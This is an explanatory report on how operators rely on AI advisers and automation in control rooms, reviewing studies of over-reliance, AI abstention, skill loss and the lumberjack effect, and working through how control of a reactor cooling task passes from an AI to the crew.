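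Three of the cases had no AI. Three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, plus a recommendation on each of the two treatments once the description ended. The researchers controlled the simulated AI's recommendations and made three of each participant's 12 wrong.

Participants made the right decision about 56% of the time without AI. With information and recommendations, they were right in 64% of the answers they settled on during the description and 68% of those they settled on afterwards, a statistically significant improvement over no AI. With the information display alone, accuracy was in between and did not differ significantly from either condition.

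The recommendations probably did not cause the whole improvement. Participants made most of their final choices before any recommendation appeared, when the displays with and without recommendations were still identical. Yet these early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the others. The 64% figure excludes wrong answers that participants later corrected, which raises it a little, but there were only 16 such corrections. The rest of the gap could be due to chance, or to participants taking more care when they expected a recommendation.

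The counts of changed answers show more clearly how participants treated the advice:

| Participant's answer before the recommendation | Recommendation | How often the participant switched |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 times (23%) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 times (6%) |

Recommendations, whether right or wrong, had little effect on people who had already decided. Under-reliance (rejecting a right recommendation) was more common than following a wrong one. These figures exclude people who had not yet chosen an answer. Those people made twelve decisions with a wrong recommendation, and six were wrong.

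Twelve of the participants said they ignored the recommendations. Some thought the advice lacked nuance, and others did not trust a system when they did not know how its developers had trained it. But participants also worried about the consequences of refusing advice in real practice, such as losing colleagues' trust or facing legal action. One trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of going against the AI than a senior colleague would be.

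Recording every recommendation in a control room could create the same pressure. An operator who rejects the AI's advice and turns out to be wrong would have a record against them, while one who follows bad advice could blame the AI. Plant managers would need to decide in advance how to treat an operator who rejects advice for a good reason.

### What pilots missed when the aid was silent

The medical staff could compare each recommendation with a full description of the case, but an operator may have to notice that the AI has left something out. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024).

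In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed when the pilots were about an hour away. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, to pilots whose version gave recommendations. But other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of room. None of the four versions of the aid had traffic information. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

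| Version of the aid | What it did | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Listed the airports with their runways, weather and distance | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Ranked the airports after the emergency began and recommended up to three | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, without recommending any | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlighted problems in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

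Only the version that gave recommendations alone was significantly worse than no AI. With eight pilots in each group, the difference between six over-reliant pilots and three could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that continuous support reduces over-reliance.

Most of the pilots who received recommendations overlooked the traffic, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the AI considered nothing outside its table and the scenario put them under no time pressure.

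Highlighting information also influenced the pilots. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. A plant display that highlights abnormal readings could influence operators in the same way, even if it recommends nothing.

A similar omission could occur at a plant if an AI ranked backup pumps by flow and pressure without access to maintenance records. Its first choice might be a pump that a technician had just taken apart. An operator who might have phoned to check before choosing from a plain list might simply take the first pump on a ranked one.

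The AI did save the pilots time. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than those without. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this is weaker. Many of the pilots with both had already planned where to land in an urgent emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. A control room crew that used an AI display during normal operation might also have a plan ready before a fault.

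### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

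An example shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator alone answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 900 correctly, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the operator wrong on 180 questions, and the reverse is true on 80. Let a be the share of the 180 on which the operator switches to the AI's right answer, and b the share of the 80 on which the operator gives up a right answer. Then:

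right answers = 800 + 180a − 80b

| How the operator uses the AI | a | b | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Switches as often as the medical staff did | 0.23 | 0.06 | 836 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Usually recognises which of them is right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 928 |

An operator as cautious as the medical staff would improve a little but waste most of the AI's extra accuracy. The operator and the AI together can beat the AI alone only if the operator is good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

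A plant should not necessarily let the more accurate AI decide alone, because the AI may become less accurate in an unfamiliar accident. Suppose its accuracy falls to 70% while the operator's stays at 80%. An operator who accepts all its advice would be right 700 times out of 1,000, while the cautious operator would be right about 816 times. Caution therefore lowers accuracy in familiar situations but can raise it in unfamiliar ones. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in a plant.

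### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices are more easily misled by incorrect advice. It also describes a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's results because comparing them with their own judgement took too much effort.

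An AI that abstains gives people less advice to evaluate. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how this affects the way people treat the advice they do receive. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their main hypotheses and rules for excluding participants before collecting data.

The 455 people in the analysis each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. The AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

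| How people saw their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (the top 115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Less expert (the other 340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance among people who saw themselves as experts. It appeared to lower acceptance among the others, but that small drop could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant.

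Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-described experts accepted advice when their own first answer was wrong. Those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. These experts also found the AI about a fifth less demanding to deal with when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues consider this the main reason for the effect, but they estimate that it explains only about two of the 15 percentage points.

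Another possible reason is that pointless advice annoyed the comparison group. Each question had two equally good answers. On two decisions, the AI that always advised recommended one answer even to people who had already picked the other. The researchers found no sign that people who faced more disagreement from the AI became less willing to accept advice, but the experiment did not compare abstention with consistently useful advice.

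A test with personal-finance questions can suggest how people react to an adviser that is sometimes silent. It supports the idea that too much advice can make confident people stop listening even when the advice is good, and that one policy may not suit everyone. Experienced operators might respond like the test's self-described experts, and trainees like the other participants. However, people's ratings of their own skill predicted their response and their actual accuracy did not, so a confident operator might respond the same way whether right or wrong.

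The experiment cannot show whether abstention would make a plant safer, because the AI's advice was always right. In a plant, operators who accept more advice may also accept more wrong advice. Suppose 8% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and operators accept right and wrong ones equally often, at the rates the self-described experts did. If their overall acceptance rate rose, they would accept proportionally more wrong recommendations.

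| AI's behaviour | Recommendations that are wrong | Acceptance | Wrong recommendations followed, per 100 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises | 8% | 38.2% | 3.1 |
| Abstains at random | 8% | 53.3% | 4.3 |
| Abstains on its weakest cases, halving the error rate | 4% | 53.3% | 2.1 |

In this example, abstention reduces the number of wrong recommendations people follow only if it lowers the error rate below about 5.7%. A poor detector of unfamiliar states might not achieve that.

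Operators also need to know what the AI's silence means. The experiment's instructions presented abstention as a sign that advice would not be especially useful, which people might reasonably take as approval of their own judgement. If a plant's AI abstains because it does not recognise the situation, the crew should be more careful than usual. The AI's message therefore has to distinguish "no fault found" from "unable to assess".

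### Remedies for over-reliance

None of the experiments described here tested licensed reactor operators with wrong AI advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without special knowledge of the task, and seven used a simulated AI. The evidence for any remedy is therefore weaker for a control room than for the office and leisure tasks that most of these studies used.

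Asking people to form a view before they see the AI's answer has the best support. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But Mastrianni and colleagues warn that earlier studies found it can make people less likely to accept advice, whether or not the advice is right. Their own results fit that warning, since participants who had already chosen an answer rarely changed it in either direction. People also tend to find systems that ask for their view first less useful.

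In the finance experiment, everyone chose an answer before seeing the AI's, but those who saw themselves as less expert switched to the AI's option about 70% of the time. Answering first may therefore protect people from over-relying on the AI only if they have some confidence in their answer. Most of the studies in the review also had participants answer before seeing the advice, so their results may understate over-reliance in a control room where operators see the AI's diagnosis before forming their own.

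The other difficulty is that a crew may not have time to form its own view before seeing the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The participants were not experts, but forming a separate view probably takes experts time too. A crew with 20 minutes could diagnose the fault before opening the AI's assessment, while a crew with three minutes might not have time for both.

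Crews could save time by splitting the work, with the supervisor reading the AI's diagnosis while the reactor operator forms one from the instruments. A pilot in the diversion study suggested something similar, comparing a delayed recommendation to a captain who keeps quiet until the first officer has given an opinion. None of these studies tested that arrangement with an AI. The two people's judgements would stay separate only if the supervisor did not reveal the AI's answer before the operator had reached a diagnosis.

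The evidence on showing the AI's uncertainty is mixed. Raees and Papangelis report that it had no effect on appropriate reliance. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which showing the AI's confidence did help, but add that this depends on the confidence figures being accurate. Inaccurate figures could give operators a reason to accept a mistake that the AI rates as likely to be correct. The language models tested on hospital records, described earlier, gave confidence levels that only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A plant should show such figures only after checking them against the AI's actual errors on that plant's faults.

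A second opinion helped in some of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In a plant, it would have to come from a person or program that tends to fail in different situations than the first AI does, since two language models often make the same mistake.

Explanations have the weakest evidence of these remedies, although regulators and buyers often ask for them. In the review, explanations that gave similar examples or listed the factors behind an answer had no effect on appropriate reliance, and some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. One type, which set out a deductive argument, did help. Mastrianni and colleagues note that explanations can raise medical staff's confidence in an AI even when they consider the explanations poor. People may not read an explanation closely unless the benefit seems worth the effort, and busy operators can spare little effort for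 reading.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the aid took into account, such as whether its flight times included the approach to the runway. Far fewer asked how it reached its recommendations. Telling them in advance that it ignored everything outside its table had not worked. A specific reminder at the moment of decision might work better, such as a note beside the AI's preferred pump that the ranking does not account for maintenance work. Designers could test this in a simple simulator exercise by having the AI recommend a pump that is out of service and counting how many operators check its status.

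## Whether operators can take over after long supervision

The people in those experiments made decisions throughout, with an AI advising them. An operator who supervises an AI controller may have nothing to decide for weeks, until a situation arises that the controller can't handle. By then the operator may be paying less attention, know less about the plant's current state, and have lost some of the skill needed to run it.

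### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep whatever is left, which usually means checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't. These can be the hardest parts of the job, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for them.

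Operators' attention weakens first during long supervision. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, but someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings helps little because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a reactor's heaters make up for a small loss of pressure, the reading stays close to normal until the heaters can no longer keep up.

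Supervisors also know less about the plant's current state. Someone running it by hand keeps in mind recent decisions and predictions of what the process will do next, which take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from automation within two minutes must act on much less information.

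Skill probably fades more slowly. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Without practice, the experienced operator's timing gets worse. If the pressure swings after a takeover, the operator may not know whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by controlling the process themselves, and that later generations would not have that experience.

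Even a skilled operator has difficulty checking the automation's decisions. If a computer decides faster and from more information than a person could, the person cannot verify the decision in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant faced this difficulty when they telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

Bainbridge thought a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Some failures, including some in pressurised water reactors, develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response however skilled the operator is. Human takeover matters most when operators have time to act but shutting down would be too complex or costly. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and did not measure how much worse operators become at handling such problems.

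### The lumberjack effect

Later experiments compared how people performed under different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of these experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the results. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse. More automation also went with lower situation awareness. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

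The 2014 analysis found that the losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On the scale of authority described earlier, an AI reaches that point when it recommends closing a valve instead of only showing that the readings disagree.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a failed takeover does than a routine error. Suppose operators have to take over once per 1,000 decisions, and more automation cuts routine errors from four to two per 1,000 decisions but raises the chance that a takeover fails from 10% to 20%. Total errors per 1,000 decisions fall from 4.1 to 2.2. But if a failed takeover does 100 times as much harm as a routine error, total harm rises from the equivalent of 14 routine errors to 22.

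Most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies included participants who weren't students. Of those four, more automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in one and made no significant difference in two. None showed a significant loss of awareness or of performance after a failure, although not all of them measured both.

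These four studies are weak evidence against the effect because they were small. One had six participants, and another had three for each degree of automation. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear crews. They used data from a 2002 Halden programme experiment, which was run for another purpose in a full-scope simulator (a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant).

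Eight three-person crews each worked with four versions of a computerised procedure system, from manual to highly automated. In each session, a crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a second valve in the same line, as the supervisor did at Three Mile Island. A disturbance such as a leak then brought the relief system into use again, as did an automatic reactor trip later in the session, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time.

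The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews responded, or on their workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect because the procedure system itself had not failed. The effect concerns automation that stops working or gives wrong advice, whereas here a valve in the plant was faulty. A system that helps crews manage plant faults might well improve their response to this one. Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used measure of situation awareness, criticised the study on other grounds but accepted the stuck valve as typical of the problems that automation cannot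 handle. The valve also prevented the automated procedure from continuing, so the crew had to intervene, but they were not tested on whether they would notice wrong instructions from the system.

The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. After each session, operators rated how important certain plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a session, operators may have worked out what they had not understood during it. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure as a way to avoid interrupting the crew, and noted that the stuck valve kept causing problems throughout the session. Even so, the ratings cannot show what operators knew when they needed to act.

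Wickens and colleagues thought eight crews might be too few, as did Endsley. If high automation delayed crews by 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between crews, a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the delay. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, which makes a large effect on handling the valve less likely.

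Endsley also argued that after the first session, crews would have expected another fault. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews differed widely in how soon they found the remedy, and that some never found it. Both could be right, since a crew may expect trouble without knowing how to fix it. But operators who expect a fault are probably more alert than those who have supervised a reliable system for months.

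The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that operators had more difficulty with being out of the loop, meaning detached from what the plant was doing, when the procedures were more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning give this little weight because the crews may have just disliked an unfamiliar system. Wickens and colleagues consider it important because the questions were directly about the problem being studied.

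The same 2018 presentation covers two other experiments. In one, run by the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. In the other, at Halden in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators intervened when systems failed. Researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, and plant experts examined each one. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected losses in performance did not occur.

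Endsley also cites a review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, people were out of the loop or had lost awareness. Experienced professionals can therefore have this problem outside a laboratory. But because the review covers only accidents and incidents, it cannot show how often people took over successfully, or whether less automation would have been safer.

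### What counts as a failure of automation

Much of the disagreement is about what has to fail. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to be useful in predicting how people will respond. Jamieson and Skraaning's classification separates several kinds of failure that an operator might meet. An AI adviser for a reactor could produce examples of three:

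| Kind of failure | Example with an AI adviser | What the crew has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The adviser stops working | A blank or frozen screen |
| Systemic | The adviser works as designed but reads a faulty transmitter | A confident diagnosis that conflicts with other instruments |
| Breakdown in interaction | The adviser changes to a mode the crew does not know about | Advice that now means something different |

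A sudden loss of the AI is the easiest of these failures to reproduce in an experiment and probably the easiest for a crew to notice. An operator who copes well when the AI shuts down may still accept a plausible diagnosis based on a bad reading. A vendor's claim that operators can take over after "automation failure" therefore means little unless the vendor describes the failure they faced.

The simulator study is evidence that licensed crews can manage an equipment fault about as well with highly automated procedures as with manual ones. It doesn't show that they would recognise wrong advice from an AI. The meta-analysis supports a trade-off in simpler tasks but doesn't reliably estimate how large the trade-off would be for a trained crew. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces.

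Even a small effect could matter. In the earlier example with 20 minutes to decide, handing over to an operator had an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 5 for shutting down. If long supervision raised the operator's error rate from 4% to 6%, the expected loss from a handover would rise to 6.5, and shutting down would be better. An experiment would need about 1,900 independent takeovers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A designer can't wait for such an experiment, so the handover rule should leave a margin for worse operator performance.

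Both sides also studied people in sessions too short to reveal skills fading over months of supervision, though such sessions can reveal lapses of attention or a poor understanding of the plant's state.

### Experiments with automated procedures

Newer nuclear experiments have mostly examined workload and routine performance. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two such experiments for the NRC. In one, 45 students with no experience running a nuclear plant used a simplified touchscreen control room to follow an emergency procedure for a total loss of alternating-current power.

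The journal article *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* reports an experiment in which students used a computerised procedure that assessed each of 25 steps. In one version the procedure waited for the student's approval, and in the other it went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. Two of its assessments were deliberately wrong. The article also reports how well students did at a second task, watching 12 gauges and tapping any that fell below 20%.

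| Measure | Waits for approval | Acts unless overridden | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, rated from 0 to 100 | 19 | 28 | Yes |
| Overall workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 22 | 25 | No |
| Accuracy on the gauge task | 59% | 65% | No |
| Time to respond to a gauge | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds | Yes |

Giving the automation more authority made students faster but did not make the work feel easier. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to override the automation added to the pressure. The main performance measure was response time, so the experiment does not show how often students caught the two wrong assessments.

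In the second experiment, 31 students used the version that waited for approval. They followed 45 steps, some of which involved changing the reactor's power, and the automated output was wrong on six. The students did well on most steps but less well when they had to watch one instrument for five minutes, and they noticed only about 60% of the low gauge readings. They rated their workload very low, which suggests that boredom may be a bigger danger than overload.

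Watkins and colleagues report that students depended on the automation in about 94% of checking steps and 47% of steps that required watching an instrument. These figures are not comparable, because the formula for checking steps counts a correct rejection of wrong advice as dependence. The 94% therefore measures accuracy rather than dependence.

Earlier nuclear studies that Watkins and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In one, automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not when operators reset alarms. In another, procedures with more automation reduced both workload and situation awareness compared with paper procedures, as the lumberjack effect would predict. In a Halden experiment, a display explaining the automation's behaviour improved operators' awareness and trust but made them worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had too much to watch.

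*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Two performed best overall, one in which the person and the computer act by agreement and one with high automation. This result helps in choosing how to share routine control, but the arrangement that works best for routine work may not best prepare operators to take over.

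The NRC uses students partly because its earlier experiments found that their workload responses resembled those of former operators on simple procedural tasks. Students are therefore reasonable subjects for studying how demanding a display is to use, but their results are a poor guide to whether operators can take over, because taking over may require diagnosing a fault that the procedure does not cover.

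### Skill loss after using AI

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken an expert's skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it.

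In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without AI. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not assign patients or doctors to AI at random. The clinics also did many more examinations after introducing it, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a smaller share than before the clinics introduced it. This suggests that a change in patients or working conditions explains at least part of the fall.

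Trainees risk never acquiring the skill at all. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A plant could have its AI adviser ask trainees for a diagnosis and offer hints before giving its own diagnosis.

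Some skills may last better than others. Pilots have to fly by hand when an autopilot disconnects, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even though many seldom practised it. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If reactor operators are similar, they would benefit more from practising how to work out what is wrong than from practising moving valves by hand.

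### What practice can do

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. To practice handling faults that develop over time, they need a simulator that changes as they act, because they cannot see a trend in still pictures of a control panel.

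No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, but instructors can use faults that are new to the crew and teach general methods, such as considering several explanations at once. The best crew in the Halden steam generator experiment used this method when it looked for a second damaged generator. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

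Licensed reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year, so they regularly practise for accidents that few of them will face. An AI adviser could undermine this practice if it is switched on in every exercise. Crews would need some sessions without it and others in which it gives wrong advice. The more reliable the AI is in service, the more of this training they need, because they will get less practice at work.

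Unaided practice may not be enough if people never learn what they missed. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out right away. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. A simulator instructor knows the fault and can show the crew afterwards which readings should have led them to it.

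## How control is transferred to the operator and back

Practice can prepare an operator to run the plant, but the operator also needs timely warning that the AI is giving up control. In 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC listed questions for developers who want people and AI to share control of nuclear equipment. Four concern the transfer of control: how the AI monitors itself, how the AI or a person identifies the need to intervene, how control passes to the person, and when and how the person can return it. The regulators left the answers to developers. Part of the answer comes from older rules about how quickly operators can act and from a well-documented air accident.

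### One handover, step by step

Suppose a reactor has shut down, and pumps are sending water from a storage tank to the steam generators to carry away the remaining heat. An AI adjusts the flow. The tank holds 216 tonnes of usable water and the pumps draw 40 kilograms a second (all figures here are invented), so the water should last 90 minutes. But as the pumps start, a pipe joined to the supply line begins to leak 20 kilograms a second, which cuts the time to 60 minutes. The AI has learned to regulate flow but not to deal with leaks, so the crew needs to find the leak, isolate it and open a second tank.

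| Step | What happens in the example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A monitoring program finds that the tank is losing more water than the pumps are drawing | The trigger comes too late for the crew to act |
| Alert | A distinctive sound and a message reach the operator responsible for the pumps | Other alarms drown it out |
| Information | The message describes the problem and the time left | The operator has to search for the cause |
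| Acknowledgement | The operator presses a button to show that the message has arrived | The operator presses it only to stop the noise |
| Control in the meantime | A simple controller holds the flow at 40 kilograms a second | The AI and the operator both adjust the pumps, or neither does |
| Confirmation | The operator selects manual control and says so aloud, and the supervisor repeats it | The operator thinks the AI is still in control |
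| No response | After one minute the alert goes to the supervisor; later the second tank opens automatically | The equipment waits for a person who is busy elsewhere |

Acknowledgement and confirmation are separate steps because pressing a button shows only that someone noticed the alert. The operator may need several minutes to understand the situation, and during that time a simple controller, like the fallback described earlier, runs the pumps. If control passed on acknowledgement, an operator who pressed the button by reflex would be in charge without knowing it.

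If the second tank opens automatically, some of its water will escape through the same leak. The crew can save more of the water by isolating the leak first, so the handover is worth attempting.

### Detecting the need to intervene

An AI can request a handover when its confidence falls, but not if it has frozen. Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a small separate program that checks for a signal from the AI every second or so and starts the handover if the signal stops. A watchdog does not detect an AI that is running normally on bad readings, so catching that fault requires a detector with its own instruments.

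The choice of what to monitor affects how early the trigger comes. In the example, the AI can keep the right amount of water flowing to the steam generators until the tank is nearly empty. A monitor that measured only this flow would detect no problem for almost an hour. One that compared the fall in the tank's water level with the flow through the pumps could reveal the leak within minutes.

Operators must also be able to take over when the AI has not asked them to, without first seeking permission. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, they telephoned for permission before taking over. The regulators suggest that training may need to cover how to recognise an AI failure, take control from the AI or correct it, and restore it afterwards. They also want the operator's displays to support transfers in normal and failure conditions.

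### The 30-minute convention

Nuclear regulators already limit how soon a plant's safety may depend on a person. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to keep a facility safe for about 30 minutes without operator action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains how its inspectors should apply this to faults the plant's designers planned for. If a fault needs a response sooner, the safety system should normally start by itself.

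ONR bases the 30-minute figure on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand what has happened, rather than on measurements of how long operators take. During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or step in if one fails, but they should not be able to turn off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. That restriction would have kept the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island.

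The convention allows exceptions. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already paying attention, has few possible faults to consider and can make the load safe by stopping. An existing plant may also rely on faster operator action if its owner can show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the crew has enough time. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests allowing at least 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site, such as opening a valve by hand.

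European regulators count the 30 minutes from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from the moment the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. If an AI spent ten minutes trying to solve the problem itself before alerting anyone, the crew would have 20 minutes left under the European definition but 30 under ONR's.

ONR does not give operators a new allowance of time whenever new information arrives during an accident, because they are already involved by then. This reasoning does not fit an AI handover well, because the operators may know little about the accident if the AI has managed its first hour. It would then be prudent to give them as much time as at the start of a new event. ONR is also revising the principles behind its guide, and has published *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) as a draft for consultation.

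The American equivalent, the American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), provides methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time requirements of manual actions that have a deadline. According to an earlier edition, quoted by GlobalSpec, its intervals are the minimum time a design must provide before the safety analysis may rely on an operator, not estimates of how long operators will take. A designer who used either country's figures to predict a crew's speed would be misusing them.

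### The latest useful handover

Engineers work backwards from the limit to find how late a handover can be and still help. In the tank example, the water becomes too low for the pumps 60 minutes after the leak starts. Suppose the second tank begins supplying water five minutes after its valve starts to open.

| Stage, working backwards | Time allowed | Must begin by |
|---|---|---|
| First tank is too low for the pumps | | Minute 60 |
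| Second tank begins to supply water | 5 minutes | Minute 55 |
| Margin for uncertainty | 5 minutes | Minute 50 |
| Crew isolates the leak and operates the valves | 6 minutes | Minute 44 |
| Crew diagnoses the problem and plans a response | 12 minutes | Minute 32 |
| Operator notices and reads the alert | 2 minutes | Minute 30 |

The same calculation as a formula is:

latest useful handover = time of limit − plant response − margin − action − diagnosis − detection

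60 − 5 − 5 − 6 − 12 − 2 = 30 minutes

If the handover comes after minute 30, the crew should still get the message, but the design can't rely on them to finish in time. If the second tank's valve has not started to open by minute 55, it has to open automatically, whether or not anyone has acknowledged the alert.

Under the UK convention, the crew gets 30 minutes between the alert and the first action instead of the estimated 14. The action must still begin by minute 44, so the alert has to come by minute 14 rather than minute 30. An AI that adjusted the flow for the first 20 minutes before alerting anyone would be in time under the estimate but six minutes late under the convention.

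A larger leak leaves much less time for a handover. At 80 kilograms a second, the tank would last only 30 minutes. The handover would have to happen at minute zero by the crew's own estimated times, and 16 minutes before the leak began under the UK convention, so an operator cannot be the safeguard against that leak, however good the alert is. If someone has to walk to the valve during the slower leak, the phone call and the walk would add 15 minutes. That would move the latest handover from minute 30 to minute 15, or to one minute before the leak began under the UK convention.

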